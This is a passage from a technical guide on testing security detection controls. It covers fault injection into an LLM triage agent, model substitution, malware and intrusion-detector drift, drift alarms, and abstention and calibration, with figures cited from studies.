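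### Faults in messages between agents

Products that divide an investigation among several agents can also lose evidence when one agent passes it to the next. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, programming and office tasks. Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when messages had lost part of their content but kept a valid format.

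Adding a second route for the evidence helped much more than changing the model. In one arrangement, the agent that gathered the evidence sent it both to a checking agent and directly to the agent that made the final decision. This arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for two arrangements with a single route. Among failed runs that the researchers could match across arrangements and models, adding the second route turned 19% to 27% into successes, while changing the model did so for less than 5%.

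The extra route made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the routes divided. Zhou and colleagues also found that resending a corrupted message repeated the error, but fetching the information again from its source could repair it. These results come from general tasks and depend heavily on the layouts the researchers chose, but the same reasoning explains why AIDA missed the attack in the second recording. Three components examined the evidence, but it all came from the same searches. For the firm, an independent source might be the laptop's own records, which an agent could query directly if the central log system returned nothing.

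### Losing the model itself

The language model is also a dependency, and it often runs on another company's servers. If it is unavailable, the firm's alerts should go to analysts or wait in a queue, with a label showing that nobody has investigated them. Testers should also cut off the model halfway through an investigation, because the agent's software might save an unfinished summary as a verdict or treat a missing answer as a decision to close the alert.

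Vendors often limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a customer can process per minute, and an attack that raises many alerts can use up this allowance. AIDA uses about 34,000 tokens per alert, so with a limit of one million tokens, it could investigate about 29 alerts a minute. If a noisy scan caused 600 alerts at once, the last would wait about 20 minutes. An attacker could run such a scan to delay the investigation of quieter activity.

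Small delays may also add up. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can inject rate limits, timeouts and malformed replies at each call to a model. When one call was delayed by a second, a simple two-agent program took about one second longer, while ChatDev, a larger system in which agents write software together, took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase for ChatDev was about 14 seconds, so a few very long runs raised the average. Some of the increase may be ordinary variation, because ChatDev's agents work differently from run to run.

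A model's reply can also arrive damaged. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that alters a model's replies in 65 ways, including server errors, empty text and text cut to 30% of its length. Its developers tested five agent systems with four models, mostly on programming and mathematics problems. Success rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points. Shortened replies did the most harm and were very hard to diagnose, because they can look like valid output. In the developers' table, only the weakest system, MapCoder, kept the same rank with all four models, although they say that all five did. For a triage agent, the obvious test is to cut off the model's final report just before a sentence that recommends escalation.

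A vendor may replace a model with a newer version under the same name, and the agent will keep working but may give different verdicts. Where possible, the firm should request a fixed version, such as the dated release of GPT-4.1 that Tsegai and colleagues used. The firm can also run a set of old alerts through the agent every day and compare the verdicts with earlier ones. If a new version changes 5% of verdicts, a set of 20 alerts has a 36% chance of showing no change, while a set of 100 has less than a 1% chance.

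The firm should compare individual verdicts as well as the overall score. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on 300 alerts with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3.5 9B, the two models made the same number of errors of each kind but disagreed on two alerts. A daily check of accuracy alone would not have revealed a switch from one model to the other.

Some products switch to a backup model when the main one is unavailable. The same test of AIDA shows how much this could matter. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall, for 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones:

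| Model running AIDA | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

If the firm switched from GPT-4.1 to Llama 3.1 8B, the agent would still produce complete reports but would close nine out of ten attack alerts. The model with 9 billion parameters did far better than the one with 120 billion, so size is a poor guide to choosing a backup. Gemma4 missed no attacks, so it might be the safest backup after Qwen3.5 if analysts could handle the extra alerts for a few hours. The firm has to run this comparison with its own agent and alerts, since instructions that suit one model may not suit another. It should also test a switch in the middle of an investigation and record in every report which model produced the verdict.

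### A test on the firm's own alerts

The firm can combine these methods in one test that runs the same alerts with and without a fault. The test needs plenty of attack alerts, because a fault may barely change the verdicts on harmless ones. In ALERT-BENCH, agents closed nearly all harmless alerts whether or not they found records, and the closure rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between the two cases. If only 1% of the test alerts were attacks, even a fault that made the agent miss all of them would change at most 1% of the verdicts.

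Suppose the firm collects 100 attack alerts and 100 harmless ones from past incidents and lab exercises, covering stolen passwords, malicious attachments and data theft as well as web scans. Testers run the agent on all 200 with no faults introduced and save every reply. They repeat this run to measure how often verdicts change on their own. Then they introduce one fault at a time into the log search, first in a single reply and then in every reply, because an agent may recover from one bad reply but not from an outage that lasts the whole investigation.

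The agent must not be able to tell that a fault is artificial. Some testing tools label altered replies so that researchers can find them later, but neither the model nor anyone diagnosing the fault should ever see those labels. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 test runs on five agent systems, with ten types of fault and a fault-free comparison. The designers removed all markers from the records before asking for a diagnosis and kept the correct answers separate.

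Testers then count three things. A changed verdict is one that differs from the run without a fault. An unreported fault is one that the agent's final report does not mention. An unsupported closure is an alert that the agent closed although nothing it received pointed to a harmless explanation. Here are invented results for the 100 attack alerts, of which the agent escalated 90 in the original run, with the fault in every reply:

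| Condition | Newly closed | Newly escalated | Unreported faults | Unsupported closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, second run | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Error message | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Empty reply | 41 | 1 | 96 | 47 |
| Last six hours of logs missing | 22 | 1 | 90 | 26 |

This agent handles error messages fairly well. It changes 11 verdicts, compared with 5 in a second normal run, but 6 of the 11 are attack alerts that it now correctly escalates. It closes the other 5, compared with 3 newly closed in the second normal run, and it usually reports the problem. When its tools return empty replies, it closes 41 attack alerts that it had previously escalated, and almost none of its reports mention missing data.

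Unsupported closures are worth counting even when the alert is harmless, because an agent that closes a harmless alert without evidence is right by luck but still scored as accurate. Counting them does not require knowing the correct verdict, so the firm can also do it in shadow mode. Software can check whether the records cited in a report appear in the saved replies, and analysts can then judge whether those records support the closure. Mazumder and Lia used a language model to label how agents responded to faults, but used fixed rules to decide whether an agent had passed.

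Some runs in the faulty condition will never receive a fault. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, this happened in 55 of 450 runs, often because the agent had made no tool calls. Excluding those runs raised the measured loss of quality from 60% to 67%. Testers should report such runs separately, because closing alerts without searching is a different problem from handling a failed tool badly.

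If empty replies cause wrong closures, the firm can add a control search whose answer it already knows. An alert comes from a logged event, so a search for that event should return at least one record. Each log source can also write a test record every minute for the control search to find. If the control search finds nothing, the agent's software can mark the source as unavailable and prevent the agent from closing the alert based on other searches of that source. Testers then repeat the same faults to confirm that the repair works, and rerun the harmless alerts to check that the repair does not send hundreds of them to analysts.

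Such a test needs to be repeated regularly. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault experiments at least once a month, with written limits for each scenario on how far quality may drop and how long recovery may take. AWS also advises companies to block a new release automatically if it handles failures worse than the previous one. That check covers only a company's own releases, so a change in the daily set of old alerts should also trigger the fault tests.

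## Testing for changes in attacks and in normal activity over time

A control can become less accurate even if all its dependencies work and nobody changes the model. Attackers write new malware, software companies release new programs, and the firm opens new offices. A test result describes only the period and place its data came from, so testers also need to find out how long it stays valid.

### Five kinds of change

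| Change | Example at the firm | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | A malware family that the model has never met | More missed attacks |
| New harmless software | A redesigned accounting program | More false positives |
| A different mix | Attacks fall from 100 a day to 10 | Lower precision, with the same error rates |
| A new site or customer | The firm buys an engineering company whose staff write their own scripts | More errors of either kind, mostly at that site |
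| A new log format | An update reports times in milliseconds instead of seconds | Many wrong verdicts at once |

A model can look worse when only the mix of malicious and harmless events has changed. Suppose the firm's control still catches 95% of malicious events and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. If attacks fall to 10 a day, it flags about 9.5 malicious events and 10 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 90% to 49%.

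*TIF* (2025), which presents a way to make Android malware detectors hold up better over time, uses the date as a stand-in for new malware families, changes to Android's programming interfaces and changes in app stores. Comparing old data with new does not separate these causes.

### How a random split uses the future

Developers often pick the held-out files at random, for example 20% of the collection. But malware comes in families of closely related programs. If ten variants of a new family appear in June and one is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so the training set almost always contains a relative. A control trained in May would have to detect the family without any of these variants in its training data.

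Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference with F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.50, F1 is 0.64. The ordinary average would be 0.70, but F1 is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number.

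One study tested two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

### Three rules for time-ordered tests

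Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules, one of which builds on earlier work.

Every training example must be older than every test example. Anything else that developers calculate from the data must also use only data older than the test examples. If they rescale the features using the whole dataset before splitting it, careful work afterward cannot repair the results, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026).

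The rule depends on reliable dates, which malware often lacks. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) excluded about 10% of its Windows files because the dates inside them conflicted with the dates of their first submission to a scanning service. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which one Android malware family starts on 1 January 2005, years before the first Android phone went on sale.

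The harmless and malicious files in each test set must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognize when a file was made. For example, if all the malware is older, it could treat any app that uses a recent Android function as harmless. When Pendlebury and colleagues broke this rule on purpose, DREBIN scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their scores in the realistic test.

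The share of malware in the test set must be realistic. In a time-ordered test, the same version of MaMaDroid, trained mostly on malware, scored 0.30 when malware made up 10% of the test set and 0.96 when it made up 90%. Removing harmless apps left fewer chances for false positives, which raised precision.

Half the files in EMBER2024's ordinary test set are malware. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan to repeat their main measurements on this set with more realistic proportions of malware, including about one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones. Testers can also use a classifier's error rates to estimate how the proportion of malware affects precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. Joyce and colleagues' classifier caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, which gives a precision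 of 99% on a balanced set. With one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, precision would be 0.9448 / (0.9448 + 55 × 0.01), or about 63%.

### Area under time

To summarize a detector's performance over several months, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of months and f(xₖ) is the score in month k. The formula averages each pair of neighboring months, then averages the results. For monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the pairs average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so the area under time is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75.

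Very different histories can give similar results:

| Monthly F1 | Area under time |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.80 |

The detector that collapses in the last month gets the highest score, partly because the first and last months count half as much as the others. F1 also doesn't show whether a decline comes from missed attacks or false positives. Testers should therefore report each month's recall and false-positive rate alongside the summary score.

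The best choice of detector can depend on how long it will stay in use. Over 24 months, a neural network had a higher area under time (0.64) than DREBIN (0.58), but DREBIN did better in the first few months.

### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because their source had too few usable apps from that year. They trained six models on apps from 2013 and tested them on later ones. The table shows F1 scores for models that examine an app's files without running it. The last column is for a method that adds 400 labeled apps a month and retrains.

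| Test apps from | Six models without retraining | Monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.71 |

Retraining helped a great deal but did not stop the decline. The method also mattered, because another method with the same number of labels scored only 0.21 on apps from 2018 onward. Many companies could do this much labeling. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 estimate that an average company can review 80 files a day by hand, so 400 files would take five days.

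The decline was uneven, and some models, with certain types of data, did better on the later period than on 2016–2017. Part of the loss may come from a threshold that no longer fits. For the LightGBM model, the chance that a random malicious app scored higher than a random harmless one fell only from 98% in 2014 to 84% in 2018–2025, while F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36. A new threshold might recover some of the lost F1 without retraining.

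The early years matter most to a buyer, because nobody would protect phones in 2025 with a model from 2013. Because of the missing year, it is impossible to tell when between 2014 and 2016 the scores dropped. In another study of Android malware, which Alharbi and Syed cite, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. The scores in *McNdroid* would also differ in real use, because Kamol and colleagues included a larger share of malware than many real systems receive and left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines flagged.

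Researchers found that harmless apps changed more than malware, especially in how their functions call each other, but this does not necessarily cause more errors. Kalný and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which harmless apps had very little effect on the decline in Android detectors' performance.

### Drift within malware families

Average accuracy across all malware can hide a sharp drop for one family. Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees to distinguish each of the six largest Windows families in EMBER2024 from harmless files. They retrained the trees every two months and tested them on files from the following two months. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but fell to 60% in the middle of the year for one called wacatac. The trees used only 10 of the dataset's 2,568 features, so a full-size detector might have been more accurate.

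Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three ways of running a model that classifies malicious Android apps by family. They used 23,190 apps from five families, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. A neural network trained once was 82.5% accurate. Retraining it on every batch raised accuracy to 96.7%. Retraining it only after a drift alarm gave 94.9% accuracy, with about 65% fewer retrainings than retraining on every batch.

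These results are probably better than a firm could expect in practice. The researchers had too few samples for a separate tuning set, so they tuned the models on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Each retrained model also learned from labeled apps in the same batch as its test apps, so the labels arrived without delay. The frozen model's score may understate its decline, because half of every test consisted of the same 20 apps from the comparison family. If the frozen model classified all of those correctly, it was right only 65% of the time on the changing family.

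### Moving a detector to another network

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in records of connections between computers. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tested several models on two widely used datasets, from 2017 and 2018. The datasets came from networks with different layouts, but the attacks in both came from largely the same tools.

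| Training data | Test data | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | Random 30% of the same data | 0.997 |
| 2017 network | Attacks left out of the training data | 0.60 |
| 2018 network | Attacks left out of the training data | 0.77 |
| 2017 network | 2018 network | 0.78 |
| 2018 network | 2017 network | 0.46 |

One attack can produce thousands of similar connections, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping all the connections from each attack in the same set removed most of the detector's apparent skill, even when it was tested on the network it was trained on.

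The effect of changing networks depended on the direction. A detector trained on the 2017 network did about as well on the 2018 network as one trained there and tested on unfamiliar attacks. Performance fell more when a detector trained on the 2018 network was tested on the 2017 one. Scores also varied by model, from 0.38 to 0.78 on the 2018 network and from 0.27 to 0.46 on the 2017 one.

Faulty data can look like drift. Other researchers had reprocessed the 2017 recordings to correct wrong labels and badly divided connections. With whole attacks again held out, the best score was 0.95 on the reprocessed version, compared with 0.60 on the original.

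Other studies have also found large losses in performance. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes a study in which near-perfect detectors did no better than chance on other datasets. Different record formats add to the problem. The two datasets in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) had only seven features in common, so detectors moved from one to the other had less information to use.

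The firm can run the control in shadow mode at a new site and count its flags there separately. If the engineering company's 200 laptops produce 20,000 events a day and the control wrongly flags 0.05% of those events, there would be about 10 wrong isolations a day, as many as on the firm's other 10,000 laptops combined.

### Why detectors decay at different speeds

Joyce and colleagues' file classifier held up much longer than the behavioral detector in *Whetstones*, probably because a single software update can change how computers behave. According to Alharbi and Syed, EMBER2024's creators think its features resist small changes over time. But the wacatac malware family caused problems in the same dataset, so performance that is stable on average may not be stable for every family.

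Detectors can rank differently from one dataset to another. McFadden and colleagues compared their own detector, which learns from rewards for correct decisions, with conventional ones that used the same features. On apps from 2014 to 2018, their detector had an area under time of 0.58, about 5 points above the best conventional detector. On apps from 2021 to 2023, it scored 0.61 but was almost 4 points below the best conventional detector.

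The three rules do not remove every source of difference. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) identifies five more factors in app sampling that can mislead researchers even when they follow all current recommendations. The firm can therefore treat a published decline as a warning about a type of detector, but it needs its own data to estimate how fast its control will decay.

### Choosing what to replay

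Replaying the firm's history shows how the control handles changes that really happened. Replay is limited because several changes usually happen together, and the next one may not resemble any of them.

Artificial changes let testers examine one cause at a time. They can convert a set of recorded events to a new log format and compare the control's verdicts on each event in the old and new formats. They can leave one malware family out of the training data and then test the control on that family. They can also remove some of the attacks to imitate a different mix of attacks and normal activity. These tests show what a change would do but not how likely it is, so the firm also needs tests on data from real changes.

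Testers also have to decide whether to retrain the model during the replay. Testing without retraining shows how fast old evidence loses its value. If testers retrain the model according to the vendor's real schedule, they can see what users would experience. Retraining needs testing too, because *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android work, found that retrained detectors may still perform inconsistently over time. A firm that cannot retrain a vendor's model can ask for the versions that were current on several past dates and test each one on data from the months that followed.

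Each label needs two dates, one for when the event happened and one for when the firm learned the correct label. Suppose a file arrives in March and no antivirus engine flags it, but ten engines flag it in June. A simulated retraining in April must treat the file as harmless or unknown, as anyone would have at the time, but the final score should count it as malware. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. The most recent months of any replay will therefore have the least reliable labels.

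Some systems retrain on the model's own verdicts instead of waiting for labels. *ADAPT* (2025) applies this method to malware detection. The method suits gradual change, so testers should also try a sudden change and check whether early mistakes lead to more later.

### Testing the drift alarm

A drift alarm warns staff that a model may no longer fit its data. Some alarms measure the model's errors, which requires labels. Others compare recent inputs or scores with older ones and need no labels.

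Alarms can fail whether or not they use labels. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an artificial change reduced the precision of a mental-health classifier from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the alarms that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. An alarm based on precision fired soon after the decline began when labels were available immediately, and later when they took a week. When labels took a month, it did not fire during the test, which covered about five weeks.

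Alarms that compare inputs can also react to harmless changes. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that a frozen model's accuracy sometimes rose during substantial drift. Kalný and colleagues tried several signals and found none that worked for every malware family. One signal had a correlation of 0.8 with the next change in accuracy for the wacatac family and −0.85 for another, so the same reading would have had opposite meanings for the two families.

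Before testing an alarm, the firm has to define when a decline begins and how late an alarm may come. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set period after the change. It counts further alarms in that period as repeats and any alarm outside it as false. Alharbi and Syed plan to measure the delay in weeks and to compare alarms at the same false-alarm rate, since an alarm that fires constantly would never be late. If no decline occurs during their test, they will report the false alarms and leave the delay undefined.

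Frequent checks produce many false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. If it tests 20 features separately, each with that 5% chance, the firm can expect about 52 false alarms a year. Small batches make this worse. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a common measure called the population stability index fired almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 samples, although nothing had changed.

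Testers should measure false alarms on data in its original order. Shuffling removes ordinary variation, such as differences between weekdays and weekends, and makes an alarm look better than it is. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds on shuffled data to give false alarms 5% of the time. On two real data streams in their original order, the rate was 68% to 99%. Thresholds based on the original order stopped the false alarms, but the alarms then missed almost all the errors the researchers had added.

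The firm can look for a compromise by replaying a quiet year, then replaying it again with twice as many false positives from a chosen week. Doubling the usual 10 wrong isolations a day adds 70 a week. Here are invented results:

| Alarm setting | False alarms in the quiet year | Weeks until the alarm | Extra wrong isolations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 12 | 1 | 70 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 210 |
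| Strict | 0 | 9 | 630 |

If an analyst needs a day to check each alarm, the sensitive setting takes nine more days of the analyst's time a year than the medium one, and it avoids 140 wrong isolations each time the rate really doubles.

### Setting an expiry date

The firm can use the same replays to set the expiry date that Srivastava proposes attaching to each test result. It first sets a limit, such as 20 wrong isolations a day or 10% of attacks missed. It then runs an old version of the control on data from the weeks after that version's release and records how long the version stayed within the limit. For example, repeating this from five start dates might give 9, 14, 17, 22 and 26 weeks.

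An expiry date after 17 weeks, the middle value, would have come too late in two of the five cases. Nine weeks is safer, but if future periods resemble past ones, there is a one-in-six chance that the next period will be shorter than all five. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 start dates, which should be far apart because a single bad month can end several overlapping periods at once.

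The nine weeks start on the date of the newest test data. If labels take three weeks to become final and the analysis takes another week, the firm has five weeks left when it receives the result. If it cannot repeat the test that often, it can accept a looser limit or restrict what the control may do on its own after the nine weeks end.

A drift alarm confirmed by staff should end the period early, as should a new model version. Opening a new office does not invalidate the results for existing offices, but the new office needs its own test.

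## Testing ambiguous inputs and the option to refer a case to a person

An input can be ambiguous even when a model is newly released and no drift has occurred. When the evidence does not show whether a program or login is malicious, any verdict is partly a guess. Some controls can abstain, which means they refer the case to a person or another system instead of deciding. Testers need to check whether such a control refers the right cases and whether analysts have time to review them.

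### Building a set of unclear cases

Like EMBER2024, a common rule for labelling Android apps leaves out unclear files. The rule relies on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The dataset used in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) labels an app as malware if at least two engines flag it and leaves out every app that exactly one engine flags. A single detection may be a false alarm or the first sign of new malware, so the rule removes the apps that should be hard for a control to classify.

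The firm can collect such files from its own records, keeping both the first scan results and later ones. The number of detections is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some products share an engine and five detections can come from a single engine.

Disagreement among experts is a better guide to ambiguity but costs more. Three analysts review each case separately, without seeing the control's verdict, and may answer "cannot tell". Testers keep the split answers instead of replacing them with the majority's. If later evidence shows the correct answer, testers record it as a second label.

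Harmless administrative work is a third source of ambiguous inputs. A backup program that encrypts thousands of files resembles ransomware, and a help desk that resets 50 passwords in an hour resembles an intruder taking over accounts. In a laboratory, testers can record an administrator doing this work and then a colleague doing the same work with a stolen account. The two recordings may differ only in a detail such as an approved change request.

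Testers can also make clear cases unclear by removing context. They might take a login that an employee's travel booking explains, delete the booking and run the case again. The control should now refer the case to a person instead of deciding it. This method takes little effort, and the testers know the truth in every case.

The set needs clear cases too, since a control that referred everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Here are invented results for the firm's control:

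| | Referred | Decided correctly | Decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear cases | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| 100 unclear cases | 35 | 41 | 24 |

The control refers unclear cases more often, but it still decides 65 of them and gets 24 of those wrong. A test set without unclear cases would show one mistake in 96 decisions.

### Calibration

Most controls abstain when their confidence is low. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 verdicts with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size:

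ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a control gives 800 verdicts with 98% confidence, and 90% of them are correct. It gives another 200 with 60% confidence, and 65% of those are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 percentage points.

Calibration matters when the firm uses costs to decide whether to refer a case. If a review costs £10 and a wrong isolation costs £200, a referral is cheaper on average when the chance of error exceeds 5%. The control in this example reports a 2% chance of error for its most confident verdicts, so it would isolate those laptops without a review. The real chance is 10%, so each isolation loses £20 on average.

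A change in the share of malicious files can make a model's scores miscalibrated even if the model still distinguishes malicious files from harmless ones equally well. On a test set that is half malware, a well-calibrated score of 90% means the odds that a file is malware are nine to one. With one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, the same score means odds of 9 to 55, or about a 14% chance of malware.

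Developers can often fix calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide a neural network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using separate labeled data, which raises or lowers all its confidences. The ranking of verdicts by confidence usually stays the same.

### Ranking errors below correct answers

That order decides which cases a control refers. If analysts can review 200 cases a day, the firm wants the control's errors to be among the day's 200 least confident verdicts, however high or low those confidences are. A control that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but analysts can't use its confidence to choose which cases to review.

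Testers measure the order with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the control decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. They rank the verdicts by confidence, accept only the most confident, and calculate the error rate as they accept more. Take ten predictions, two of them wrong:

| Coverage | Error rate if the two errors have the lowest confidence | Error rate if they have the highest confidence |
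|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Both models are 80% accurate. If the firm can review half the cases, the first model makes no mistakes on the other half, while the second gets two out of five of those wrong.

The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, here from one accepted prediction to ten. It is 0.031 for the better order and 0.486 for the worse one, and a random order would average 0.2. Even with a perfect order, the area is above zero if the model makes errors, so Herzog and colleagues subtract the lowest possible area. The excess is 0 for the better order and 0.455 for the worse one. This excess still depends partly on the number of errors, so they read it alongside ordinary detection scores.

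The curve counts a missed attack and a false alarm as one error each. In the firm's data, where only one event in 10,000 is malicious, harmless events would largely determine the curve's shape. Testers should therefore draw separate curves for "malicious" and "harmless" verdicts.

### Conformal rejection

Conformal rejection compares each new case with past cases of the same class. Two systems made it well known in malware research: Transcend, from 2017, and its successor Transcendent, from 2022. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, describe the basic procedure:

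1. Developers train the model on one part of the labeled data and set another part aside as a calibration set.
2. They choose a measure of how unusual a case is for its class. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that class.
3. They calculate this measure for every case in the calibration set.
4. For a new case, the control takes the class that the model predicts. It finds the share of calibration cases in that class that are at least as unusual as the new one. This share is the p-value.
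5. If the p-value is below a threshold, the control refers the case. Otherwise it accepts the verdict.

Suppose the model labels a program malicious with a probability of 70%, which gives the program a score of 0.30. If 20 of 1,000 malicious calibration programs score 0.30 or more, the p-value is 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the control refers the program to a person. The model labels another program harmless, also with a probability of 70%. If 80 of 1,000 harmless calibration programs score 0.30 or more, the p-value is 8% and the control accepts the label. The same confidence can therefore lead to different decisions for the two classes.

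Someone still has to choose the threshold for rejecting a verdict. Transcendent's designers searched for thresholds that gave the best F1 score on accepted cases while rejecting fewer than 15% of cases. Yumlembam and colleagues object that a fixed limit is too rigid, because the number of verdicts that should be rejected varies. They use the harmonic mean to balance the share of correct verdicts that the control accepts against the share of wrong verdicts that it rejects.

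Either way, the threshold comes from old data. If new cases no longer resemble the calibration set, the p-values are no longer reliable, and the control may refer too many cases or accept too many errors.

### Thirty months of Android apps

AURORA, Herzog and colleagues' evaluation method, tests whether a classifier's confidence remains useful as apps change. In a 2026 revision of the study, they compared ten Android malware classifiers and four conformal configurations based on Transcendent. Two of the classifiers each had two alternative confidence scores, which made 16 combinations.

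The main dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. The researchers trained the classifiers on apps from 2021, then ran them on later apps in time order. Each month, they updated the classifiers using correct labels for 400 apps. They used the first half of 2022 to set the referral thresholds and measured results over the next 30 months. At the start of each month, they reset the threshold so that it would have referred an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months.

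Depending on the combination, the 400 least certain apps contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of a month's errors. A random choice of 400 apps would have contained 11.7%. Selecting apps by confidence was therefore better than chance, but analysts who reviewed only those 400 would have missed at least two-thirds of the errors.

The table shows seven of the 16 combinations. DRMD is McFadden and colleagues' detector, and the others are neural networks.

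| Classifier and confidence score | F1 on all apps | Errors among the 400 least certain | Change in F1 after referrals (points) | Apps referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 30.6% | +0.1 | 10.3% |
| DeepDrebin, own probability | 38.5% | 30.3% | −7.4 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin, conformal with five-way split | 38.4% | 26.7% | +7.0 | 11.4% |
| HCC, own probability | 39.1% | 27.4% | −13.3 | 10.2% |
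| HCC, fit with similar training apps | 39.1% | 17.2% | +4.1 | 16.2% |
| CADE, own probability | 38.3% | 21.4% | −35.5 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance from typical apps | 38.3% | 18.0% | +4.2 | 12.7% |

DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin was best at ranking its wrong verdicts as less confident than its right ones over the whole risk–coverage curve. When CADE used distance from typical apps as its confidence measure, 16.8% of the most confident 1% of its verdicts were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. Many of its errors were apps that looked typical of the wrong class, so no confidence threshold would have sent them to an analyst.

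In nine of the 16 combinations, abstention lowered F1 on the apps that the classifier still decided. This can happen even when abstention lowers the error rate. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 apps, catches 50 of 100 malicious ones and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.59 and its error rate is 7%. It then refers 45 apps: 30 of its correct detections, 10 false alarms and 5 malicious apps it would have missed. On the remaining 955 apps, the error rate drops to 5.8%, but F1 also drops, to 0.42, because the classifier has referred most of its correct detections.

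The falls in F1 show that the accepted verdicts can be worse than the classifier's usual ones, which matters if the firm lets accepted verdicts trigger automated actions. The firm might still be better off, since analysts could confirm those 30 detections. Herzog and colleagues did not model the analysts' review, so their results do not show that abstention makes the firm less safe overall.

All four conformal configurations raised F1 on the accepted apps by 6.0 to 7.0 points, but their ability to rank errors declined faster than that of the underlying classifiers. The comparison used the 400-app target instead of Transcendent's own threshold search, so it tests the conformal score more than the complete system.

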